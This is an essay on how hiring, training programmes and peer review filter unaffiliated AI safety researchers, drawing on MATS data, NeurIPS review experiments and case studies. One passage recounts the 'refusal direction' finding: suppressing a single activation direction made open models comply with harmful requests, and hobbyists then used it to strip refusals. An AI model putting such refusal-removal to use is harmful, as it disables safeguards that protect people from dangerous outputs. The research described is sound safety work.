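Hiring also affects whose ideas spread. Most professors work somewhere less prestigious than where they trained, and they bring the methods and questions they learned there. Wapman and colleagues calculate that a typical American-trained professor can expect to train 2.4 times fewer future professors than their adviser did. Graduates of top departments therefore spread those departments' ideas, while a researcher with no students has to rely on people finding the paper.

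### What AI safety employers ask for

AI safety employers don't seem to publish what share of their staff arrived without a degree or a previous research job, but their job advertisements show what they require of applicants.

In a job advertisement, Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, asks applicants for full-time jobs to have a bachelor's degree or "an equivalent combination of education, training, and/or experience". The engineer would meet that requirement through her years of software work. Principia, a small research group in London, advertised a six-month research job in early 2026 and asked for a CV and a brief statement, among other things. It offered $40,000 to $50,000 in total but could not sponsor a visa. Small organisations with short-term funding may be open to unusual candidates, but only to those who can already work in the country and can afford to take a job that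 might end in six months.

Government institutes have less freedom in how they recruit. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the civil service, which by law generally has to appoint people on merit after an open competition, so managers have less room to hire someone they know. Security clearance can also be an obstacle, especially for people who have not lived in Britain for long.

Employers may not hire according to their stated requirements. The best published check on this comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit that supports the charitable movement behind much AI safety funding. *Predictors of success in hiring CEA's Full-Stack Engineer* (AK. and Ben_West, 2022) reviewed one of its hiring rounds and found that traditional qualifications were almost uncorrelated with getting an offer. Candidates with long experience at prestigious employers often failed, and some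 with little formal education succeeded.

This is encouraging for the engineer, but a search for one programmer leads to very few offers, so even a fairly strong preference for qualifications could have gone unnoticed. Programming is also easier to test than research. An employer can watch someone fix a bug in an hour, but may need months to find out whether they choose good research questions.

### Training programmes as a substitute credential

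Many people without a research background now enter the field through a training programme. MATS is the best documented of these programmes because of MATS (2026), an unsigned set of analyses that seems to be an internal planning document for the autumn 2026 intake.

MATS made offers to roughly 5.5% of applicants for summer 2026. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the programme, had earlier put its acceptance rate at about 15% and said that many rejected applicants were already "very proficient researchers or engineers". Transformer reported in 2025 that applications had risen about twentyfold in three years.

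A doctorate is not necessary. Of the 63 people MATS admitted in winter 2023–24, 10% had a PhD, 17% had a master's degree as their highest qualification and 48% were still studying. The remaining quarter or so presumably had a bachelor's degree or none. The mix may have changed since, because admission is now much more competitive.

For summer 2026, a language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and then scored the rest. For experimental research, half the score came from research skills, 35% from technical ability and 15% from soft skills. The top 600 or so could apply to individual mentors, who ranked the people they wanted.

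The scoring system favours some outsiders over others. It multiplies the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant, by 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it is distant. The engineer's paper is about AI safety, so she would get full credit for it without a university affiliation. A biologist with an equally strong record in biology would lose 40% of the research score.

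MATS says that 75% of fellows who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and it said in an earlier announcement that around 10% had co-founded organisations. It is unclear how much of this success is due to the programme. A programme that accepts one applicant in 18 would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing, and some of the strong applicants it rejected must have found safety jobs anyway.

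MATS alumni credit both learning and credentials. In a 2025 MATS survey with 123 respondents, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni.

The Anthropic Fellows Program is closer to a long job trial. Fellows spend four months on a research project with a mentor from the company. Anthropic says that applicants don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers, and that over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time. The main technical requirement for the cohort starting in January 2027 is strong Python programming, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). In one early cohort, over 80% of fellows produced papers, which they can also show other employers (University of Chicago's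 *Anthropic Fellows Program*).

After working with someone for four months, an employer hardly needs to know where they studied. But Anthropic faces the same problem earlier, when it chooses fellows from applicants it doesn't know. Work permit requirements can also exclude people. According to one advertisement, Anthropic could not sponsor visas for fellows, who needed the right to work in the UK, the US or Canada. MATS does help its fellows get US visas.

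### Why employers prefer people they know

Alex Altair found it easier to recruit people he already knew. In an interview with Transformer, he described an unknown applicant as "literally a random person from the internet".

The formula for statistical discrimination given earlier helps explain this preference. An employer who has worked with someone for a year has a reliable impression of them, but relies more on the group average when judging a stranger from a CV. The stranger may be just as good, but finding out takes time. If 250 people apply and each application takes half an hour to read, a team of five spends about three weeks of one person's work on reading before it interviews anyone.

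A reference from someone the employer trusts gives a reliable impression with less effort. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a reference from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who did not. The 7.2% is misleading because it includes 412 people with no reference on file, most of whom had probably dropped out or failed before MATS collected references. Leaving them out raises it to 8.9%, which still makes applicants with a safety reference more than twice as likely to be ranked. Some of that gap must reflect experience, since people get these references by doing safety work.

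Social ties strengthen the effect. Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often have close friends and partners at each other's organisations. The non-profit METR, which tests advanced AI models, has hired people from the funding and recruiting organisations around it. An engineer in another city could do excellent work for years without meeting anyone who could vouch for her.

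AI-written applications make personal connections more valuable. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites evidence from Galdin and Silbert that employers now value tailored applications less. *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？* (冷眸, 2026) summarises a mathematical model by Itai Ashlagi and three colleagues at Stanford and Cornell, in which employers rely more on experience as applications become less informative. The people who lose most are those who would suit the job but have no experience. In some cases, a cheap test partway through the hiring process can restore their chance.

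Suppose a paid trial costs an employer $2,000 and reliably shows whether an applicant is suitable, and a suitable recruit is worth $10,000. The trial is worth running only if the applicant has more than a 20% chance of being suitable. If one in ten unknown applicants is suitable, the employer won't offer any of them a trial.

The employer could add a $100 test that 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones pass. Out of 100 unknown applicants, 8 suitable and 18 unsuitable people would pass. Each person who passes would have a 31% chance of being suitable, so the trial would be worth running even after paying for the tests. But if AI tools raise the pass rate among unsuitable applicants to 60%, that chance drops to 13% and the employer goes back to ignoring unknown applicants. Cheap tests therefore help outsiders only if AI can't easily do the tests for them.

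The employer in this example also ignores what the job is worth to the applicant, which is why companies in Ashlagi and colleagues' model test fewer people than would be best for everyone.

### How well do tests and interviews work?

Psychologists have for decades compared applicants' scores on selection methods with their later job performance. In a well-known 1998 review, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reported a correlation of 0.54 for work tests and 0.51 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions. The correlation was 0.38 for unstructured interviews, 0.26 for reference checks and 0.10 for years of education.

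Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that the usual statistical corrections had inflated many of these figures. They lowered the estimated correlation with job performance to 0.33 for work tests, 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Even the best methods therefore predict performance only roughly. A correlation of 0.33 means a test accounts for about 11% of the differences in performance.

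These studies mostly concern ordinary jobs, and a doctorate may matter more for research jobs because earning one involves doing research. Still, an employer who rejects people for lacking a degree without giving them a work test is probably using the weaker method.

Some evidence from AI safety casts doubt on coding tests. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers three cohorts that took the same commercial test. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. Yet among those admitted, the correlation between test scores and mentors' later ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three cohorts.

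MATS concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight. The figures support giving it less weight, but they don't show that coding ability is useless, because mentors rated only the people who got in. Someone admitted with a poor coding score presumably had other strengths. For example, suppose coding and research judgement are unrelated among applicants and matter equally, and a programme admits the top tenth on the two combined. A coding test with a correlation of 0.35 among all applicants would then have a correlation of only about 0.09 among those admitted.

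The actual average was even lower, at about −0.09. People who got in despite poor scores did at least as well as everyone else, so MATS had probably been giving the test too much weight. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants with poor scores would have done.

Nothing else in the application predicted performance very well either. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers three cohorts of fellows. The available information, including level of education, coding scores and, in two cohorts, reviewers' marks, accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Each figure comes from fewer than 70 fellows, so some of the apparent fit is luck. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. MATS concludes that applications can help identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the best applicants is largely guesswork.

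A test of research judgement may be more useful to outsiders than a coding test. For summer 2026, some applicants took a "research taste" test. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, it predicted mentors' choices about as well as the main score did, although scores on the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03). The test therefore seems to measure something that background and technical skills don't capture. Finding out whether it also predicts good research would require ratings from mentors who have worked with the fellows.

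Interviews could become cheap enough to offer to everyone if AI conducts them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel in which a company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applicants to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants with the AI interviewer received more offers, and more of them started work and stayed through the first weeks. These were customer service jobs, which are very different from research jobs. But *Better Together* (2025) suggests that reports from AI interviews may be especially informative about early-career technical applicants, whose CVs reveal little. Unknown applicants who would have been rejected at the CV stage have the most to gain from a guaranteed interview.

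### Would a limit of three papers help outsiders?

AI has also made publication lists less informative, because people can now produce papers much faster. In 2026 a group of theoretical computer science professors proposed two guidelines for hiring committees, which Lance Fortnow quotes in *How Will We Judge?* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity.

The first guideline would have a committee consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier works. The second would have it check more thoroughly than before that candidates understand those works, for instance by asking them to explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

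Some hiring committees and funders already consider only a few papers. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that every hiring committee she has served on in Europe asked for three papers, and that German and Dutch funding agencies also limit how many they consider. She publishes about one paper a year and has a stable job. However, only one or two of the jobs she applied for used this format, and committees still look at the full publication list to judge experience.

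A limit of three papers per applicant would help someone who works slowly and alone. The engineer could submit her one paper, and a rival from a large laboratory could no longer impress the committee with twelve. The rival would still have an advantage, because they could pick the best three of the twelve. If every applicant's papers had the same average quality and the same spread, the rival's best three would be expected to average about 1.2 standard deviations above that mean, while someone with only three papers would have to submit all of them.

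The exemption for earlier work favours people with established careers. A professor's former student might list eight papers from before July 2026 and three from after, while someone who started research in August 2026 could list three at most. This advantage will fade as the older papers become less relevant.

The second guideline looks more promising for outsiders. The engineer spent eight months on her experiment and could answer detailed questions about it, which someone who had a model write a paper over a weekend might struggle to do. But a blackboard talk only helps candidates who reach the interview. If committees give less weight to paper counts when shortlisting, they may give more to recommendation letters and the name of the applicant's university.

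Fortnow doubts that letters can fill the gap, because their writers already exaggerate and AI now seems to write many of them. He also expects candidates to word their statements about AI use carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once committees start judging them on those statements. When he headed a department, he asked each candidate to pick one paper, but he isn't sure his colleagues always read it.

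In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) urges committees to state in this year's job advertisements which kinds of work they will reward. Clear criteria would be most useful to people with no supervisor to tell them what committees want. But most university jobs would still require a doctorate, so the proposal would mainly help little-known people who already have one. Safety employers could adopt the idea more easily, by asking any applicant to submit one piece of work and answer questions about it for half an hour.

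The main obstacle is finding those half hours. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their research, and that AI would read applications more thoroughly than professors do, especially applications from universities the professors know less about. But he suspects that computer science departments would feel "queasy" about handing the job to AI.

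## Do these filters keep out useful AI safety work?

These filters must keep out some useful safety work, because reviewers and selection committees turn down good work by all kinds of authors. Nobody has measured how much useful safety work by unaffiliated researchers is lost this way. Several well-known ideas in the field came from people with no research employer, but most of those people already had a mentor, collaborators or a following.

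Useful work can go missing in four ways:

- A venue rejects the paper, and the author gives up on it.
- The author never submits it.
- The author makes it public, but the people who could use it never read it.
- Nobody does the work, because the person who would have done it found no job or grant.

Rejection is the easiest of these filters to study because conferences keep records of it. It often only delays a paper. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. They found 680, of which 427 had been published at another conference or in a journal and the rest were only online. The other 584 (46%) had either disappeared or changed beyond recognition, and many of those that disappeared were presumably weak.

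At ICLR 2025, authors withdrew a quarter of the papers that reviewers had scored before there was a decision on them. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) estimate in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that about 256 of the withdrawn papers belonged in the top quarter of all submissions. An author with no colleagues to tell her that everyone gets bad reviews may be more likely to withdraw, though nobody seems to have checked.

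The fourth kind of loss, papers that never get written, could be the largest, and it leaves the least evidence. MATS turned away about 2,080 applicants for summer 2026. Some will have found another way into the field, and others would never have produced anything useful, but there is no way to measure what the rest would have contributed.

### Why safety researchers don't submit

In *Publish or perish*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, David Krueger described urging safety researchers outside academia to publish at machine learning conferences. The reasons they gave him for not doing so were that the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, and that they were too busy. Krueger called this a stylised account of a few conversations, so it doesn't show how common each reason was.

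Other researchers object to the delay. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend the time writing. Suitable reviewers and venues are also scarce. *An alignment journal coming soon* describes peer review in alignment as fragmented, with "significant gaps" in what existing venues cover.

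These reasons come mostly from people who were already well connected. The engineer with the paper on monitoring AI agents doesn't already work with everyone she wants to reach. She is more likely to be held back by not knowing how to write a conference paper, something doctoral students learn from their supervisors.

Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, offer a simple model of the decision. An author submits if

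chance of acceptance × value of acceptance > cost of submitting.

Suppose acceptance is worth only twice the work of submitting to a researcher at a well-funded non-profit, whose colleagues read her drafts anyway. She should submit only if her chance of acceptance is above 50%, and few authors have that chance at a conference that accepts about a quarter of papers. Acceptance might be worth ten times the usual work to the engineer because it could get her a job, so a 10% chance would be enough. If she has to learn the format and this triples the work, she needs a 30% chance.

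The model includes only the author's gains. In the discussion of Krueger's post, one commenter argued that most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people, so authors who weigh only the downsides for themselves will publish too little. Another, who had worked on alignment full-time for two years without submitting a paper, replied that aiming for conferences could cut some people's other output by half or more. Both could be right about different people. A result that outsiders can build on is worth writing up properly, but a half-formed idea may benefit more from another week of thought.

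Reluctance to submit has probably declined since 2023, given that the big conferences now accept many more safety papers. But that growth is weak evidence about people who had nobody to teach them how to write such a paper.

Posting on a forum avoids the burden of submitting but can leave the work unread. One commenter who showed LessWrong articles to people in machine learning summed up a typical reaction as "never heard of the author, I assume there is a reason for that". Others could not relate the articles to any code or mathematics they knew. Krueger has written that some established academics think people on LessWrong speak confidently about things they barely know. Readers may therefore discount a good post because of the site's reputation as well as its author's obscurity.

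Peer review doesn't guarantee readers either. The commenter who had never submitted a paper sometimes contacted people who had published neuroscience articles in journals. According to the commenter, some said that perhaps no one else had read their article in detail, apart from the referees and their own circle.

### What a filter costs when good papers are rare

An example with invented numbers shows how these losses compare. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers from unknown authors, 30 of them useful, and 1,000 from known authors, 150 of them useful. Reviewers treat both groups equally, accepting 70% of useful papers and 10% of the rest.

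| | Unknown authors | Known authors |
|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Useful papers | 30 | 150 |
| Useful papers accepted | 21 | 105 |
| Other papers accepted | 97 | 85 |
| Share of accepted papers that are useful | 18% | 55% |
| Useful papers rejected | 9 | 45 |

Even without bias, reviewers reject 9 useful papers by unknown authors. If bias cut the acceptance rate for such papers from 70% to 60%, reviewers would reject 12. Ordinary mistakes would still account for 9 of those rejections, and bias for 3.

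Readers can miss more useful papers than reviewers reject. Someone with time for only a few papers has good reason to start with known authors, because 55% of their accepted papers are useful, compared with 18% of those by unknown authors. If every reader did this, nobody would read the 21 useful papers by unknown authors that passed review.

Barring unknown authors would lose all 30 useful papers but avoid reviewing 1,000 papers. If each paper gets three reviews of three hours each, reviewing the unknown authors' papers takes 9,000 hours, or about 430 hours for each useful paper found. For known authors the figure is about 86 hours, so a conference that wanted to find as many useful papers as possible per hour of reviewing would favour them. But 430 hours is a third of the roughly 1,300 hours that the engineer spent on her paper over eight months, so finding a useful paper takes much less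 time than producing another one.

That depends heavily on how many weak papers arrive. If AI tools let unknown authors submit another 4,000 papers and none were useful, only 4% of their accepted papers would be useful, down from 18%. Reviewers would then spend more than 2,100 hours for each useful paper they found, longer than the engineer took to write hers.

### Five ideas that got through

In August 2020 a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist posted "interpreting GPT: the logit lens" on LessWrong. A language model processes text in layers and normally uses only the last layer's output to predict the next word. nostalgebraist applied the same prediction step to GPT-2's earlier layers and could see how the prediction changed from layer to layer. The post gave no institution, and nostalgebraist does not seem to have submitted it anywhere, though the blog already had a following. The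 method needs only a few lines of code, and researchers soon adopted it. In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues published a more reliable version, the "tuned lens", which trains a small correction for each layer.

**Grokking.** Neel Nanda studied why some small neural networks first memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly start getting new ones right. He took apart a tiny network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 positions. It had turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using a school trigonometry formula:

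cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

Nanda found that this mechanism had developed gradually, well before the sudden improvement. This suggests that looking inside a network could give researchers warning of a new ability, which would help with safety. He and Tom Lieberum posted the work on the Alignment Forum in August 2022. Nanda was then an independent researcher, but he had recently worked on interpretability at Anthropic. ICLR accepted an expanded version with co-authors at Berkeley in 2023. Nanda went on to lead a team at Google DeepMind.

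**Sparse autoencoders.** A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the model's activity as a combination of a few items from a much longer list, with the aim that each item has one clear meaning. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted early results on the Alignment Forum in December 2022. They were affiliated researchers, working at Conjecture, a London start-up. Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and others developed the idea further through MATS and EleutherAI, a research collective that began online. They posted a paper in September 2023, and ICLR accepted it for 2024. Anthropic published a larger study in October 2023, and many laboratories adopted the method.

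**Glitch tokens.** Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, fellows at MATS, found that GPT models behaved strangely when asked to repeat certain strings, such as the username "SolidGoldMagikarp". The strings were in the models' vocabulary but had hardly appeared in their training data. Rumbelow and Watkins posted the finding on LessWrong in February 2023 and apparently did not submit it to a conference. The next year, Sander Land and Max Bartolo at the AI company Cohere published an automatic way to find such strings and showed that many other models had them.

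**The refusal direction.** Andy Arditi and colleagues found that one direction in a chat model's internal activity largely controls whether the model refuses a request. Suppressing it made 13 open models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Arditi was a MATS fellow and was listed on the paper as "independent". He had co-authors at universities and Nanda as a mentor. They posted the result on LessWrong in April 2024, and NeurIPS accepted the paper that year. Hobbyists soon used the technique to remove refusals from open models.

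There seems to be no public record of a venue rejecting any of these five. They show that someone without an ordinary research job can influence the field, but they don't show that someone without connections can. Only nostalgebraist, who already had readers, appears to have worked without a mentor, a recent employer or a group in the field.

All five are also about how models work internally. An outsider can often do this research cheaply on a small public model, and sceptical readers can rerun the code. Readers can't check an unknown author's argument about how governments should regulate AI as quickly, so these cases may make outsiders' prospects look better than they generally are.

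The ideas' usefulness for safety is also debatable. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in this kind of interpretability "misguided", and Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of it, according to Transformer. Some language researchers complained to the magazine that newcomers to interpretability often reinvent existing methods. Sparse autoencoders are a partial example, since academics had applied a closely related technique to language models in 2021.

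If a filter had stopped Cunningham's group, the field would have lost little time, because Anthropic's study appeared within weeks. A filter does more harm the longer it takes someone else to have the same idea.

### Why successes can't reveal the losses

We know about these five ideas because they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how many equally good ideas from unaffiliated researchers the filters kept out. The list of successes would be the same whether the filters had kept out one or 95.

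Famous rejections have the same problem. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for conferences to publish more criticism of past work, lists several. NeurIPS rejected a 2014 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues on knowledge distillation, now a standard way to train a small model to imitate a large one. In 2024 it rejected a safety paper that then won a best-paper award at ICLR 2025. The safety paper's senior author said that its main contributions had hardly changed. These authors worked at leading institutions and could try again. The rejections show that reviewers miss excellent work, but an author who gave up after one rejection would not appear on such a list.

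A rejected paper's later success doesn't establish that the reviewers were wrong, either. *ReviewGuard* (2026) gives this warning about its list of rejected papers that later collected hundreds of citations or more. The authors may have improved the paper after it was rejected, and a paper can attract citations because its topic became fashionable.

### How often review misses a good paper

NeurIPS has twice run an experiment in which it gave the same papers to two separate committees, and these experiments are the best evidence on how much chance affects review. In the 2014 experiment, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and each accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

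*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021. NeurIPS duplicated a random 10% of submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, who didn't know about the experiment. Of the 882 papers still under review when authors received their first reviews, 203 (23%) got different decisions. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. As in the earlier experiment, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if NeurIPS had run the process a second time.

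A paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other, or 18% if withdrawn papers are excluded rather than counted as rejected by both. Some of the other 82% would probably have been accepted on a third or fourth try.

Stricter selection made the results more arbitrary. The two committees picked 29 and 25 papers to highlight and agreed on only three of them. The choices of a programme that accepts one applicant in 18 may also be arbitrary, although it judges applicants on different information.

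Two committees can disagree about a paper without either being wrong, because some papers could fairly go either way. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the 23% disagreement rate fell to 16% if they ignored disagreements where an area chair had marked the decision as one that could change. Committees can also agree on a wrong decision, such as rejecting a paper because all the reviewers undervalue its unfamiliar approach. Cortes and Lawrence argue that inconsistent mistakes are better than consistent ones, because a paper that one committee misjudges can succeed with another.

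Cortes and Lawrence also looked at the papers' citations seven years later. Review scores had no detectable correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak but detectable one among rejected papers (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising poor papers than good ones. The difference between the two correlations may be partly an effect of selection, as with the coding scores of the applicants MATS admitted. But Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, found almost no relationship between ICLR scores and how far papers later changed the direction of research, even with accepted and rejected papers combined.

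Chance may now matter more than it did in 2021. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a statistical model to ICLR's public first-round scores and used it to simulate the conference. In the simulation, a paper in the top tenth had a 13% chance of rejection in 2023 and 25% in 2027. Most of the deterioration in the last year came from fewer reviews per paper and a scale with only four scores, and much less from reviewers disagreeing more. The simulation leaves out the later discussion, which can correct mistakes. It also defines a good paper as one that many reviewers would rate highly on average, so it misses good work that most reviewers would dislike.

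### Did medical journals reject the best papers?

A study by Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015) is probably the best-known evidence that experts overlook important work. They followed manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, explains that they compared accepted manuscripts with rejected ones that were published elsewhere. The journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

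Rejecting all of the top 14 papers is weaker evidence against these journals than it seems, because they rejected nearly everything. If they accepted 7% of manuscripts at random, they would still reject all 14 about 36% of the time (0.93^14). Legally Sociable's *Many top-cited papers initially rejected by good journals* (2014) quotes a news report that the journals rejected 772 manuscripts without review, about three-quarters of the sample. By chance, 10 or 11 of the top 14 would be among them, and 12 were.

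So the result suggests that editors were bad at spotting the very top papers, although 14 papers are too few to be sure. It doesn't show that they were biased against brilliant work. They judged the other papers better, and generally weeded out weak manuscripts. Reviewers at economics journals show a similar ability. In *What does peer review know?*, Clancy describes a study by Card and DellaVigna in which rejected papers with better reviews later got more citations than those with worse reviews.

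These journals and conferences mainly judged work by researchers affiliated with institutions. Their mistakes show how unreliable review is in general, but an unaffiliated author's risk of being misjudged could be higher or lower.

### Do safety experts agree on what is useful?

Deciding whom to fund or hire is harder in one respect than reviewing papers, because funders and employers may have only a plan to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well safety researchers agree about plans. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated 135 short research proposals, with four people rating each. Pairs of raters then discussed their disagreements and could change their ratings.

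Before the discussion, two researchers who compared the same two proposals agreed on the better one 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. After it, agreement with researchers from the other pair rose to 68% when the rater felt strongly confident, but raters felt that confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons. Agreement across all 353 was 49%. Discussion seems to have helped people recognise which of their judgements were sound, without improving the rest.

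Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals where a confident rater saw a large difference in quality. They estimate that researchers agree on these pairs 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested matched the raters' choices 60% of the time.

Experts would probably agree more about real applicants. An AI model had written all 135 proposals, and Baig and colleagues had already filtered out weaker ones, so the remaining differences may have been small. The raters also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, according to a commenter on *TASTE* whose estimate matches the schedule Baig and colleagues describe.

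More time would fix some disagreements, such as those where one researcher had misread the proposal (17% of cases) or didn't know about relevant earlier work (9%). It wouldn't fix others, such as those where the researchers had different expectations, for instance about how future AI systems would behave (23%), or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%). One careful expert could therefore reject an applicant whose plan depends on an unpopular assumption, while another accepts them. This affects applicants from famous laboratories too, but they can more easily get a second opinion.

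### The case for protecting attention

Without these filters, somebody would have to read everything. By early November 2026, reviewers had written 125,048 reviews of the 40,458 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that these reviews took 188 years of full-time work, at three hours each. Much of that time came from people who could otherwise have been doing research.

Weaker filters can also make the problem worse. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, researchers hold back papers they privately think are poor, because submitting takes effort and reviewers will probably notice. When submissions rise, editors must use less suitable reviewers or ask the good ones to do more, so review becomes less accurate. Poor papers then have a better chance of being accepted by luck, so more of them are submitted. AI makes this worse by reducing the effort of writing a paper, which had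 helped deter poor submissions.

Reviewers already let some careless work through. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports on citations found by GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text. A made-up citation shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers checked it, though it doesn't prove that the paper's results are wrong.

Weak proposals can be harder to recognise than made-up citations. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for the Anthropic Fellows Program, against proposals by professional safety researchers. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that an AI had written either. Baig and colleagues had chosen the two from 40 and tidied them up. Two proposals are only anecdotal evidence, but they suggest that selectors, like arXiv's moderators,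 can no longer infer much from a stranger's competent writing.

A filter doesn't have to rely on reputation, though. In the earlier example of 5,000 papers from unknown authors, 30 of them useful, suppose a ten-minute check kept 90% of the useful papers and removed 80% of the others. Reviewers would then read 1,021 papers in full and accept about 19 useful ones, spending about 530 hours in total for each. That is a quarter of the time per useful paper that reviewing everything would take, and only two more useful papers would be lost. Barring unknown authors would lose all 30. Scarce attention is therefore a much better argument for a quick first check than for ignoring unknown authors, provided that such a check exists and AI can't easily pass it.

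### How to measure what is missing

To measure how much useful safety work these filters keep out, researchers would need to start with work that didn't get through. They could randomly sample papers by unaffiliated authors from conference rejections, little-read forum posts and repositories such as Zenodo. OpenReview profiles would help identify authors with no institution. For comparison, researchers would also need accepted and rejected papers by affiliated authors.

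Experts would read these papers with the authors' names removed and in the same format. They would need a concrete definition of "useful", such as whether the result would change what a safety team works on next. Citations would be a poor substitute. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* points out that rejected papers come out later, often after revision, and that papers in prominent journals get extra citations because of where they appear.

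The sample would have to be large. If 3% of the papers were useful, estimating that share to within one percentage point would take about 1,100 papers. If three readers each spent three hours on every paper, the reading would take roughly 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work for one person. That is a lot for one study, but less than 3% of the time ICLR's reviewers spent on the first round for 2027.

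The readers' mistakes would be a bigger problem than the cost. Suppose that 3% of the papers were useful, and that the readers recognised 90% of these but also wrongly approved 5% of the others. They would call 7.6% of the papers useful, and nearly two-thirds of those would be false alarms. A second panel, equally accurate but making independent mistakes, could then read only the approved papers. About 91% of the papers that both panels approved would be useful.

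Authors could help decide which papers to read first by ranking their own. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) found that the papers researchers ranked highest among their own ICML 2023 submissions later got more citations, even among rejected papers. This works only for people with several papers to compare, so it would not help with the engineer's paper.

Existing papers don't show what people would have done with a job or a grant. To find out, a training programme could randomly assign some places among applicants who narrowly missed out. Comparing what those who got a place and those who didn't produced over the next three years would show how much work is lost by turning such people away, after accounting for what they do on their own. A similar experiment could offer randomly chosen forum authors paid help with turning a post into a paper, then count how many more of their papers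 other researchers used, compared with authors who weren't offered help.

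## What have conferences, journals and forums done to judge work on its merits?

Some conferences have tried to keep authors anonymous for longer, and some journals ask reviewers whether a paper is sound instead of whether it is important. AI safety researchers have built forums that anyone can post on, and in October 2026 they opened a journal that pays its reviewers. No venue appears to have published separate results for unaffiliated authors, so we can judge most of these measures only by the obstacles they remove and their drawbacks.

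### Stopping authors from publicising preprints

Double-blind review protects authors less once their paper is online under their names. From 2018, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, tried to limit this by barring authors from posting preprints under their own names between a month before the submission deadline and the conference's decision. The computer vision conference CVPR set a lighter rule for 2022, letting authors post on arXiv but telling them not to promote their papers on social media during review.

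Both rules made it harder for famous groups to advertise a paper to the people reviewing it. But a ban on preprints also makes it harder for unknown authors to get their work seen. If the ban lasts four months for each submission, and the engineer with the paper on monitoring AI agents is accepted on her second attempt, she could go eight months with nothing public to show an employer. A professor could still send the draft to fifty colleagues during that time. The ban also exempted papers that were already online when it began, which favoured people who finished early.

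ACL dropped its ban on posting non-anonymous preprints during review in early 2024. The main objections were that the ban slowed a fast-moving field and hurt junior researchers who needed people to notice their work, while there was little evidence that it made review fairer. Reviewers still receive manuscripts without names.

The ICLR studies described earlier have conflicting findings on whether early posting gives well-known authors and institutions an extra advantage, so they don't settle whether ACL was right. A ban would do little to protect the engineer's anonymity, because few reviewers would have heard of her preprint. She would gain only if it stopped her better-known competitors from publicizing their papers early.

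### Asking whether a paper is sound

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that opened in 2022, mainly asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. The paper doesn't have to be a breakthrough. If the engineer tested two monitoring systems but wrote that monitoring fails in general, a reviewer could ask her to limit the claim to those two systems and then accept the paper. A conference reviewer might call the narrower result too minor.

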